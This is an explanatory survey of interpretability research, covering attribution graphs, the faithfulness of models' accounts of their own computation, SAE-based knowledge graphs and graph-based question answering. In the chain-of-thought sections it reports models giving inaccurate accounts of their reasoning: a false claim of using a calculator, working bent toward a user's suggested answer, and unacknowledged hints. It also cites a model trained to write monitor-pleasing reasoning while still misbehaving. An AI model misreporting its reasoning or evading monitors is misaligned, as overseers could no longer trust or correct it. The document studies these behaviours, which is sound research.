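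The output still needs careful reading. The hand-made diagram has separate boxes for Dallas and Texas, and the arrow between them shows the first step of the reasoning. The output combines them into one box, "Dallas Texas", so that step is no longer visible. The complete graph for the Dallas question also includes clusters labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo", which barely affect the answer. Some of the longer descriptions are garbled, such as one for the Iowa cluster that refers to "'Rapids' in relation to NYC".

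### Grouping features by their descriptions

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method. They made graphs of the small model Gemma 2 2B with a free library that Anthropic released for outsiders to trace other models. GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest to those groups, and merges or drops groups that don't help. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

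The researchers wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. For 97 of them, the pipeline produced a group for the right state or country. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features, but GPT-5 mini failed to group them. In the third, no suitable features were left after pruning.

GPT-5 mini is given the question and Gemma's top three answers, so it could write "Texas" from its own knowledge of where Dallas is. It is instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions, but that doesn't guarantee that it does. Patel and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the features in these groups. Suppressing the features made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely, both on questions Gemma had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. So the groups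 do seem to contain features that matter for the answer.

They also compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A judge model saw a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81 to 83% for automatic groups of similar size, where guessing would give 10%. But the pipeline forms its groups from those same descriptions, so this test favors the automatic groups. When the judge had to match groups with the texts that activated their features, both kinds of group scored roughly 82%.

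Cheap labels let researchers search for graphs worth examining by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Gemma continuing sentences from Wikipedia, for about $50 at five cents each. GPT-5.4 rated them for signs of interesting computation, and the researchers looked at the ten it selected and found two interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Several groups in the graph concerned rivers, although the text doesn't mention water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been representing a river before naming it. In the other, the model was about to name a category of Academy Award, and the graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other films. Nobody reviewed the remaining 990 graphs, so the number of good ones the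 filter missed is unknown.

The pipeline ignores the graph's arrows, so GPT-5 mini isn't given any information about which feature influenced which. It also isn't given the layer or word at which each feature was active. Its output is a list of active concepts, and a person who reads "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" supplies the order from their own knowledge of geography. That works for questions whose solution everyone knows. On addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 group names described any step of the arithmetic, although the groups still scored well on coherence tests. Patel and colleagues conclude that such tests measure whether the features in a group belong together, but not whether the group reveals anything about the computation.

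### Two groupings of the same graph

Comparing two methods' labels for the same prompt shows how much the grouping depends on choice. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, also worked on Gemma 2 2B and the Dallas prompt. They check how each feature behaves on several related sentences, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". They label one feature "Say (capital)" because, across these sentences, it is active on various small words, always just before "capital". In the original prompt alone, it looks like a grammatical feature because it is most active on "is".

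Their method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A graph that people had annotated for the same prompt has 21 features in five supernodes. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the 458 features, and 30% passes through the 21.

To see which grouping was better, Birardi and Paulo took questions about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the original state's features and boosting those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 states when their method chose the features to boost, and for 38 when people chose them. Random features never worked, and features chosen only for their high influence worked for at most 6 states. So the labels do pick out the right sort of feature. But the test is generous, because it counts a state as a success if any of several combinations of features worked,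 at whatever strength worked best. It also doesn't distinguish a grouping of 21 features from one of 458, so two people could draw quite different diagrams of this answer and an intervention might well support both.

The graph also depends on the units used to build it. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on neurons instead of transcoder features, it could group only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the feature graph has a group for Vermont, but the neuron graph doesn't. A reader who saw only the neuron graph might think the model had skipped the middle step.

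### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They judged this by impression, without a formal criterion, and their published examples come from the successes. They say that even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does, and they call their simplified diagrams subjective. The Dallas diagram is therefore a poor guide to what a reader could expect for an arbitrary question.

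The number of steps in a graph can depend on the stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they built the graph with a separate transcoder for each layer, it contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that kept reinforcing one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into first-layer features, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the model really does go back and forth between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark".

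The graphs also leave out inactive features by design, so they can't explain an answer that depended on a feature staying off, unless a researcher already knows which one to add. Error nodes can also hide the cause of an answer. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't find out what had led the model to refuse.

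The most serious gap is in explaining attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model correctly chose B. In the graph, this choice comes from a feature that marks the correct option and was active just after the letter B, but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

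## An addition problem and the model's own account of it

Tracing how a model reached one answer takes a trained researcher an hour or more, while asking the model takes seconds and gets a reply in plain English. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas question tried both with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered 95 to 36 + 59. Asked how it got that, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and every step is correct, but the attribution graph for the answer shows a different one.

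### Two routes to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit.

| Route | What it takes from the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

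The two results together give the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The labels are approximate, since the "near 92" feature responds to a range of sums. The full graph also has a third route of medium precision.

The last digit comes from what the researchers call a lookup table, a set of features that each respond to one pair of endings, such as 6 and 9. The model needs this intermediate step because of how features work. A feature adds up what it receives from each number and becomes active if the total is above zero. Writing $f(a, b)$ for that total,

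$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. Suppose a feature were active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The left side would be positive, so at least one term on the right would be too, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

The researchers checked the routes by suppressing features in the model itself. Without the "ends in 6" features, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Without the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the pattern isn't exact. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit route.

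Part of Claude's account fits the graph, since the model does combine 6 and 9. But the graph contains no carrying step, and the account omits the rough estimate that appears in the graph. Attribution graphs leave out some of the computation, so this one can't rule out a carry. It is much better evidence for the estimate than against a carry. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats accounts like this as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous, because "carried the 1" is a specific claim about a step that nobody found.

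### Why it described the school method

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of sums, most of which describe carrying, and the model learned to write similar ones. To predict "95" after "36 + 59 =", it only had to get the number right, by whatever internal method worked. Anthropic doesn't test this possibility. One test would be to train a model on text in which people explain sums by rounding, and see whether its explanations change while its internal method stays the same.

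It is unclear whether a newer model would describe its addition more accurately. Later studies have looked for carrying inside other models, with mixed results. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the activations of the open model Olmo 3 7B, much as *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) had for a Llama model. Dalton then tried to change the carries, using 64 pairs of sums that differed in one carry. Replacing activations from one sum with those from the other never produced the answer that the new carry implied. A more flexible method, which learns what part of the activation to swap, produced that answer in at most 12.5% of cases.

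*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, shows how easily a test can wrongly detect a carry. In one set of examples, a Llama model seemed to hold a "carry the one" variable in its middle layers. But the carry and the tens digit always changed together in those examples, and the test failed completely when the researchers used sums in which they didn't. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for each digit, with carries probably handled by some other mechanism. So "carried the 1" may be closer to the truth for some models than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dalton didn't ask Olmo how it had added, so there is no account from the model to compare with its computation.

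### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude wrote its account after answering. Many users now see a chain of thought (CoT) instead, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The model can read this text and use it to reach its answer, so a CoT has a better chance of being faithful.

Sometimes the model's written reasoning matches what it computes. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, and its graph showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out unaided. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers then added to the prompt that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote that the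 cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. When they suggested other answers, it arrived at those, and each time the written steps looked like ordinary working.

Tracing is too slow for large numbers of answers, so researchers usually put hints in the prompt and read what the model writes. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would have chosen a different one without the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

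These rates depend a lot on the test. In a separate study by James Chua and Owain Evans, which Barez and colleagues also cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's specialised training in reasoning, did so 7% of the time. That training may make models more likely to mention hints, though the study's figures here cover only one pair of models.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change if they removed the hint. It predicted a change 8.6% of the time, but its answer changed on two thirds of the test questions. Larger models also leave things out. GPT-5.2's stated principle about the car dilemma, for example, omitted gender.

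If a model rarely mentions the hint in a hint test, its stated reasoning leaves out something important. Frequent mentions are less informative, because a model can mention the hint and invent everything else. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, since a model might omit the hint but accurately report other things that affected its answer.

Many researchers rely on CoT anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mention CoT in their abstracts. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on CoT being a true account of the model's computation. This was also the case for 14 of the 35 medical papers.

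### Parallel work told as a sequence

Barez and colleagues argue that CoT is often unfaithful because of how language models are built. A model runs many processes in parallel but writes one word at a time. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, it may simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the multiplication table for 8, and calculate it. The written explanation describes only one of these processes, even if the others also affected the answer.

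A model may also have several ways to reach the same result. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning doesn't change the answer, which suggests the line had little effect. This kind of test is hard to interpret, because the model may have reached the answer another way once the line was gone, or the edited text may have been so unlike its usual writing that it behaved unpredictably.

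The argument explains why models leave things out, but it doesn't show that they have to. A single sentence can describe two parallel routes, as in "I estimated that the sum was near 92 and worked out that it ended in 5." Barez and colleagues don't require every detail, and they count an explanation as faithful if it names the causes that mattered and correctly describes how they fit together. Claude's account of 36 + 59 would fail this standard whether or not parallel computation can be put into words. The problem gets harder when dozens of routes each contribute a little, because no short account can list them all. Much of the evidence also comes from small models, such as Llama 2 7B.

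The main reply is that some written reasoning is part of the computation. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each word. For a problem that needs more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. These written steps affect the answer, which an account written afterwards can't do.

Dalton found evidence of this in Olmo. The study compared three versions of the model from successive stages of training and blocked each from using chosen parts of its earlier working. Blocking a line that used a carry affected what followed more than blocking a random line, at least in the fully trained version, and mattered less in the earliest version. All three versions also got more answers right when given working written by the fully trained model. So carrying the 1 is a fair description of what Olmo does with its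 written working, even though nobody could control a carry inside the model.

A model may need to write something without needing those particular words. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models solved problems they had failed before, once researchers added meaningless filler such as rows of dots. Other studies found that models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Part of the benefit of CoT may therefore come from the extra computation that longer text allows. Hiding or changing a specific step, as Dalton did, is a better test than checking whether the model does worse without any CoT.

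Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tried to make an explanation depend on the same working as the answer. The model first writes a short piece of working $R$. It then produces the answer $A$ and the explanation $E$ separately, without seeing one while it writes the other:

$$A = \text{LLM}(H \cdot R \cdot C_{\text{answer}}) \qquad E = \text{LLM}(H \cdot R \cdot C_{\text{explain}})$$

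Here $H$ is the conversation so far and $C$ is a command to answer or explain. In a fictional mortgage review, the working is "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits record decisions about the loan-to-value ratio, income, age and debt, and the last records that the mortgage is approved. The explanation gives these decisions in sentences.

They also trained models to multiply eight numbers by fixed weights and report whether the total was positive. Without the working, Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing, and its answers agreed with its explanations 47% of the time. With the working, accuracy rose to 94.5% and agreement to 99.5%. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that every reason in the explanation affected the answer. Changing one digit of the working and checking whether the answer and explanation both change would be a stronger test.

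Graphs can also help check written steps. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, made an attribution graph for each step written by Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the shape of the graph. Given one wrong and one right arithmetic step, the classifier rated the wrong one more suspicious 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best rival method. On school maths word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. To catch 95% of the wrong steps there, it would also have to flag about 80% of the right ones. Even a perfect check of this kind would pass Claude's account of 36 + 59, because the arithmetic is correct.

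### The comparison with people

People also give reasons that don't match how they reached a decision. Someone who knows that 6 + 9 is 15 usually can't say how they recalled it. Barez and colleagues still think models should be held to a higher standard of faithfulness than people. In medicine or law, others can check a person's reasoning against documents and qualifications, but CoT often comes with no such check. Training can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. In one experiment they cite, researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and it learned to write such reasoning while still misbehaving.

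Their last argument, which seems the strongest, is that researchers can inspect a model's activations, while nobody may freely inspect a person's thoughts. If researchers can check a model's account against its computation, they can also correct the account, and perhaps the model can learn from the corrections.

### Models trained to explain themselves

Li and colleagues tried this with three kinds of question. For each kind, they used an existing interpretability method to get the right answers, then trained a copy of the model to give them. The original stayed unchanged, so strictly speaking the copy's answers describe the original.

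- **What does this feature respond to?** The researchers insert the feature's direction into the copy's input as if it were a word. The right answer is the feature's label on Neuronpedia.
- **What would happen if an activation changed?** The model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace an activation with one from "Rome is the capital of". They run the experiment to find out whether the answer changes, and to what.
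- **What would happen without the hint?** They remove the hint from a multiple-choice question and run the model again.

If a model has special access to its own workings, a copy of it should learn to explain it better than another model can. Li and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B explain both themselves and each other. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole answer right.

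| Question | Model explained | By its own copy | By the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Changed activation | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model was better at explaining itself, so the result isn't just due to Qwen being the stronger explainer. Training made most of the difference, since untrained Qwen scored 5.0% on changed activations and 8.9% on hints.

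It is less clear how much of this is introspection. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the inserted activation, it still got 59.9% right, compared with 64.0% when it was shown the activation. Qwen was mostly predicting its own behaviour from the text of the question, and it did better this way than Llama did with the activation.

The older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features just as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B did. A judge model gave the older model's descriptions 77 out of 100 and the copy's 76. Qwen scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 after extra training to match its activations to those of Llama 3.1 8B. Having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model.

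The trained models are also limited by the tools that supplied their answers, including by errors in Neuronpedia's automatic labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero and attributed 43.5% of the zeros to poor supplied labels. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but it was labeled as concerning technical computing terms. The trained model correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts, but its description scored zero.

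They didn't run the same check on high-scoring descriptions. If the model learned to repeat a wrong label, the judge would give it full marks.

The answers about changed activations come from real experiments, but in all of them Li and colleagues replaced the activations at one word in a block of eight or nine layers. If information is spread over many words, such an experiment may find no effect, and the trained model will learn to predict none. The answers to the hint question are the most reliable because they record what the model did, though they don't explain why.

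None of the three questions would get a model to explain how it added 36 and 59. Researchers would need to train it on correct accounts of how it computed many sums, and those accounts would have to come from attribution graphs. It might then learn to mention the rough estimate, but it would leave out whatever the graphs missed.

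## A knowledge graph built from a model's features on a biology textbook

An attribution graph covers a single answer. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) tried to map how a model organises a whole subject. The Stanford researchers ran one of Google's Gemma 2 models on *Concepts of Biology*, an introductory textbook, and recorded which features were active in each sentence. They then joined the features into a knowledge graph in which each link has a short written description of the relation.

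### Filtering out what isn't biology

The features came from *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Winnicki and colleagues used the SAEs for layers 20 and 21, each with about 65,000 features. Many of these features respond to punctuation, formatting or stock phrases, so a graph containing them would mostly describe how textbooks are written.

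The researchers also ran the model on a history textbook and a geology textbook to find the biology features. They favoured features that were more active in the biology book than in the other two, and those whose activity was concentrated in particular sections of it. A feature for phrases like "as shown in the figure" would rank low because it would be active in all three books, while one for photosynthesis would rank high by both measures. A feature for fossils might rank lower despite its relevance to biology, since geology textbooks discuss fossils too.

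This gave a shortlist of 30,000 features. The researchers discarded those with missing or superficial labels and gave the rest to a language model, along with example sentences from the books and the titles of the relevant chapters. The model checked whether the biology sentences contained the concept in the feature's label, whether the concept belonged in biology, and whether it fitted those sentences better than the comparison sentences. A useful feature could therefore be dropped if its label was wrong.

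The filter can only select from features that the SAEs found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked how many of these features SAEs could recover. Three of the four SAE types they tried, including the type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. If real activations are similar, a concept missing from the biology graph may still be present in the model.

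### Features in the same sentence

The simplest links join features that occur in the same sentences. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activity on any word passes a threshold set for that feature. With $C_{aa}$ for the number of sentences containing feature $a$, $C_{bb}$ for the number containing $b$, and $C_{ab}$ for the number containing both, the weight of the link is

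$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

Suppose feature A is present in 40 sentences, feature B in 30, and both in 20. Then 50 sentences contain at least one of them, and the link between them has a weight of 20/50 = 0.4. The researchers keep only each feature's strongest links. They also make graphs for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters, counting a feature as present if it occurs in any sentence of that unit.

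The formula, called Jaccard similarity, stops a very common feature from having strong links to everything. If A were present in 1,000 sentences, including all 30 that contain B, the link would have a weight of only 0.03. But two unrelated features can still have a strong link if both are common. If each occurs in 80% of chapters, both would occur in about 64% by chance and at least one in 96%, which gives a weight of 0.67. That is higher than the weight for the real association between A and B. Few features are present in most sentences, so the problem mainly affects the chapter graph.

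A weight of 0.4 means that two features tend to be active in the same sentences. It has no direction, and it doesn't show that either feature affects the other. Features for lungs and oxygen could be strongly linked just because biology books mention lungs and oxygen together, which anyone could find out by counting words. Winnicki and colleagues don't compare their graph with one made from the text alone. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that features active in the same documents also tend to lie near one another in activation space. This is some evidence that co-occurrence reflects more than the layout of a book, but features can be close together without one influencing the other.

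### Links from one layer to the next

The researchers link features in layer 20 to features in layer 21 through a transcoder, the kind of stand-in used to trace the Dallas question, to get closer to the model's computation. Each transcoder unit detects one pattern in the input activation and adds another to the output activation. These units are about as readable as SAE features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) looked at 50 of each without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder units and 38 SAE features.

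For a source feature $a$, a target feature $b$ and a transcoder unit $k$, the evidence for a link at one word is

$$E_{abk} = g_a \times A_{ak} \times t_k \times G_{bk} \times g_b$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are 1 if the feature is active on that word and 0 if it isn't. $A_{ak}$ measures how well feature $a$ matches the pattern that the unit detects, $t_k$ is the unit's activity, and $G_{bk}$ is how much the unit's output raises feature $b$. For example, if the source "lungs" and the target "gas exchange" are both active, then invented values of 0.5 for the match, 4 for the unit's activity and 0.3 for its effect give evidence of 1 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. The evidence is zero if either feature or the unit is off. The weight of the link is the sum of the evidence over all units and all words in a sentence.

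This link has a direction and a possible route, which the co-occurrence link lacks. But both features have to be active on the same word, so the link misses anything that attention brings in from elsewhere in the sentence. The graph also leaves out units that suppress a feature. And "gas exchange" might have been active in layer 21 anyway, because a concept present in layer 20 is often still present in the next layer. Winnicki and colleagues write that a link is "not a literal claim of unique causal structure". An intervention could test a link like this one by switching off the unit and checking whether "gas exchange" weakens, but the paper doesn't include any.

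Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on similar links in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, they used activity statistics to find 262,735 cases where a feature in one layer and a feature of the next layer's MLP output together seemed to produce a third feature. When they removed the MLP feature, the third feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 14.5% of cases. That is a demanding threshold, and some of the other links may have weaker effects. In Gemma 3 4B, they tested only the 30,000 most promising links, and 40% met this threshold.

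The results partly support Winnicki and colleagues' evidence score, which rewards features with matching directions. In Pythia, 70% of links passed when the MLP feature's direction closely matched that of the feature it was supposed to produce. But most of the links with strong effects joined features whose directions didn't match closely.

Some graphs are called "causal" without a test of this kind. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) fits an equation that predicts the activity of each feature in GPT-2 Medium from the activity of the others, and draws the equation's largest terms as arrows. The interventions set a feature to zero in the equation, not in GPT-2. On average, features with many outgoing arrows had 5.7 times the effect of random ones, but many of the random features had no outgoing arrows, so they could not have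 had any effect in the equation.

### Putting a relation on each link

Winnicki and colleagues have a language model write a short phrase for each link, because a number alone doesn't explain how two concepts are related. The model receives sentences in which both features are active, and others in which only one is. It checks that the sentences actually contain both concepts, then proposes a relation. Automatic checks reject phrases that are too general or that repeat the features' labels. If the evidence is weak, the software uses cautious wording instead.

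Reading the sentences can correct a misleading label. One link joined a feature labelled "yellow" to one for national parks. Most of the sentences containing both features were about Yellowstone, and the sentences containing only one helped to show that the link concerned a place name rather than the colour of parks.

The phrase also adds information that the activity data doesn't contain. Suppose the features for haemoglobin and oxygen have a link of 0.4, and the labelling model is given the sentence "Haemoglobin binds oxygen in the lungs" and outputs "binds". The graph now contains the triple haemoglobin, binds, oxygen, which is correct and looks like knowledge taken from Gemma. But the only evidence from Gemma is that the two features were active in the same sentences. The word "binds" came from the textbook or from the labelling model's training. If the book had misprinted "binds" as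 "destroys", the same two features might well have been active, and the phrase could have become "destroys".

For each link between layers, the language model reads the sentences with the strongest evidence for that link and has to write a phrase with a direction. A reader will probably take a phrase like "leads to" as a causal claim, though the evidence behind it is the score above. Winnicki and colleagues don't report how often the written relations are right.

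### Merging features until a sentence is readable

A single sentence can activate thousands of features, and its graph may be too crowded to read even after filtering. The researchers therefore sort the features into a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broader ones above. To build the tree, they compare the meanings of the features' labels, split the features into smaller and smaller groups, and have a language model name each group.

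When they draw the graph for a sentence, they merge a group into one supernode if at least two of its features are active and no link runs between them. Features for the trachea and the bronchi might become "airways", but if the graph has a link from one to the other, they stay separate so that the link remains visible. In the geography example, ADAG put Dallas and Texas in one box, which hid the first step of the reasoning. A rule like this would have kept them apart if the graph had a link between them.

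The weakness is that the groups depend on what the labels mean, whereas ADAG groups features by what they do. The feature labelled "yellow" would presumably end up among the colours even if it mostly responds to Yellowstone in this book.

### Whether the graph recovers the chapters

The graph resembles the book's table of contents, which is the main evidence that it captures something real. On a map of the features, inheritance, biotechnology and the respiratory system occupy different regions. Within the respiratory region, the chapter's sections overlap but can be told apart. Winnicki and colleagues also assigned each feature to the chapter it was most associated with and measured how closely features from the same chapter were connected.

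| Unit used for counting | Share of link weight within a chapter | Distance within chapters, relative to distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% | 0.83 |
| Paragraph | 81% | 0.78 |
| Subchapter | 58% | 0.85 |
| Chapter | 23% | 0.98 |

In the sentence graph, 87% of the total link weight is on links between features from the same chapter, but features from the same chapter are on average only 17% closer together than features from different chapters. The paper doesn't give these figures for a random selection of features or for a shuffled book.

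The result is harder to interpret because the chapters influenced which features were chosen. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge that they used statistics about chapters and subchapters to filter the features, though they didn't use chapter labels to draw or cluster the graph. If a filter kept only features active in a single chapter, features from different chapters could never share a sentence, and 100% of the link weight would fall within chapters, whatever the model was computing. The real filter is less strict, but it also biases the result toward links within chapters.

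The chapters might also show up simply because they cover different topics. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) prove that training an SAE amounts, under certain assumptions, to fitting a topic model, a statistical method for finding themes in a collection of documents. They conclude that features are better understood as themes than as controls for steering a model. If so, we would expect features to sort a textbook by topic, and that sorting would reveal little about how the model reasons about biology.

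The chapter structure might appear even if the model had learned no biology. As Chen noted, SAEs can score well even on a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on random versions of Pythia and found that the features tended to respond to only one or a few words. Such features might be enough to separate a chapter on breathing from one on inheritance, because each has its own vocabulary. Running the whole procedure on a model with random weights would show how much of the chapter structure depends on what Gemma has learned.

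Winnicki and colleagues don't claim that their graph explains the model's reasoning. They leave open whether graphs of this kind could do so more faithfully than a written chain of thought, and describe theirs as a prerequisite for that comparison. They also didn't test whether the graph helps people understand the model.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) studies reasoning more directly, using problems whose steps form a known graph. Probes could predict from a model's activations how deep in the graph a step was and which steps were connected. Shifting the activations towards the correct graph also fixed some wrong answers and left most right ones unchanged, which suggests that the model uses this structure. But the researchers supplied the graph, so the method can't yet reveal steps that nobody expected.

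### An earlier graph, decoded from Llama 2

Two years earlier, in *Unveiling LLMs*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024) had tried to get the facts from the model itself. They gave Llama 2 7B short claims, such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", and asked whether each was true. At every layer, they summed the activations at the claim's nouns and verbs. They then ran Llama on a second prompt with the letter "x" in place of the claim, and replaced the activation for "x" with this sum. Llama output a verdict and a list of supposed facts, such as IsDate(Christmas Day, December 25). The researchers turned these facts into triples and drew one graph per layer to show how the facts changed as Llama processed the claim.

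The first three layers gave usable output only 40% of the time, and their output was often about the words themselves. For instance, pieces of the name "Bojack Horseman" came out as "Jackman". Layers 5 to 21 produced fuller facts about the people and things in the claim. After layer 26, more than 90% of the outputs were unusable.

Some of the graphs seemed to show where Llama went wrong. For the claim that George Lucas founded a visual effects company, the graph at layer 9 listed his company, Industrial Light & Magic, separately from its abbreviation, ILM. By layer 19, the full name was linked to Lucas and the abbreviation to special effects. Llama's final output failed to name Lucas as the founder. Bronzini and colleagues think the split caused the error. That is plausible, but they didn't repair the split inside the model to see whether the output improved.

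A reader also can't be sure that the facts were in the activations. The second prompt contained three worked examples, the last about the Beatles. When the inserted activation carried little information, Llama sometimes wrote about the Beatles instead, even for a claim about Batman's sidekick Robin. Other errors would be harder to spot. The inserted activation passes through all of Llama's layers again, so it may carry only the name "Charlemagne", with Llama retrieving the other facts during the second run. Bronzini and colleagues had no independent record of what each layer contained, so they could only judge whether the facts seemed relevant.

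The verdicts decoded in the second run also often disagreed with Llama's own. The two matched at an average of 54% of layers when Llama judged a general-knowledge claim to be true, but at only 14% when it judged one to be false. Unusable outputs may account for part of the disagreement. Two of the three worked examples were true statements, which may also have biased the second run towards "true".

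## Answers and drug predictions explained by paths in a knowledge graph

Bronzini and colleagues had no way to check whether the facts they decoded were in Llama's activations. Some question-answering systems instead find a path through an outside knowledge graph, from something named in the question to an answer, and show that path as the reason. Anyone can check each step in the graph, but the model may still have answered from memory.

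### One question from start to finish

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, asked several systems which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the athlete Nate Robinson played for. Answering takes two steps, finding his teams and then the one with that song. The correct answer is Washington Huskies football. The facts come from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph.

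Think-on-Graph, a system from 2024, moves through the graph from one thing to the next. At each step, the language model chooses which relations to follow and which of the results to keep, at most three in this comparison. This keeps the search manageable, but it can miss the answer. Suppose the question is about directors who have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. If the model keeps 3 of the 97 winners, it can no longer find a director who worked only with the other 94. Some entries in Freebase also have a code instead of a readable name, so the model can't judge them. On the Robinson question, Think-on-Graph never reached the individual teams. After 32 calls to the language model, it used the model's own knowledge instead and answered "University of Washington", which is the university rather than the team.

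Liu and colleagues' own system, Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR), has the model choose only relations, so it doesn't have to discard any people or teams along the way. It handles the question like this:

1. Starting from Nate Robinson, the software lists the relations that lead onwards. The model ranks them and picks the one to his team records, then the one from those records to teams. This gives eight candidates.
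2. The model notices that the question contains a condition it hasn't used yet. It searches for a relation that could test the condition and finds "fight song".
3. A database query combines both chains and returns the only team that satisfies them.

If the first chain of relations gives the set $E_{\text{cand}}$ and the condition is true of the set $E_{\text{con}}$, the answer is whatever is in both:

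$$E_{\text{final}} = E_{\text{cand}} \cap E_{\text{con}}$$

The whole process took six calls. If a chain turns out to be wrong, the model can go back and try the next-best relation.

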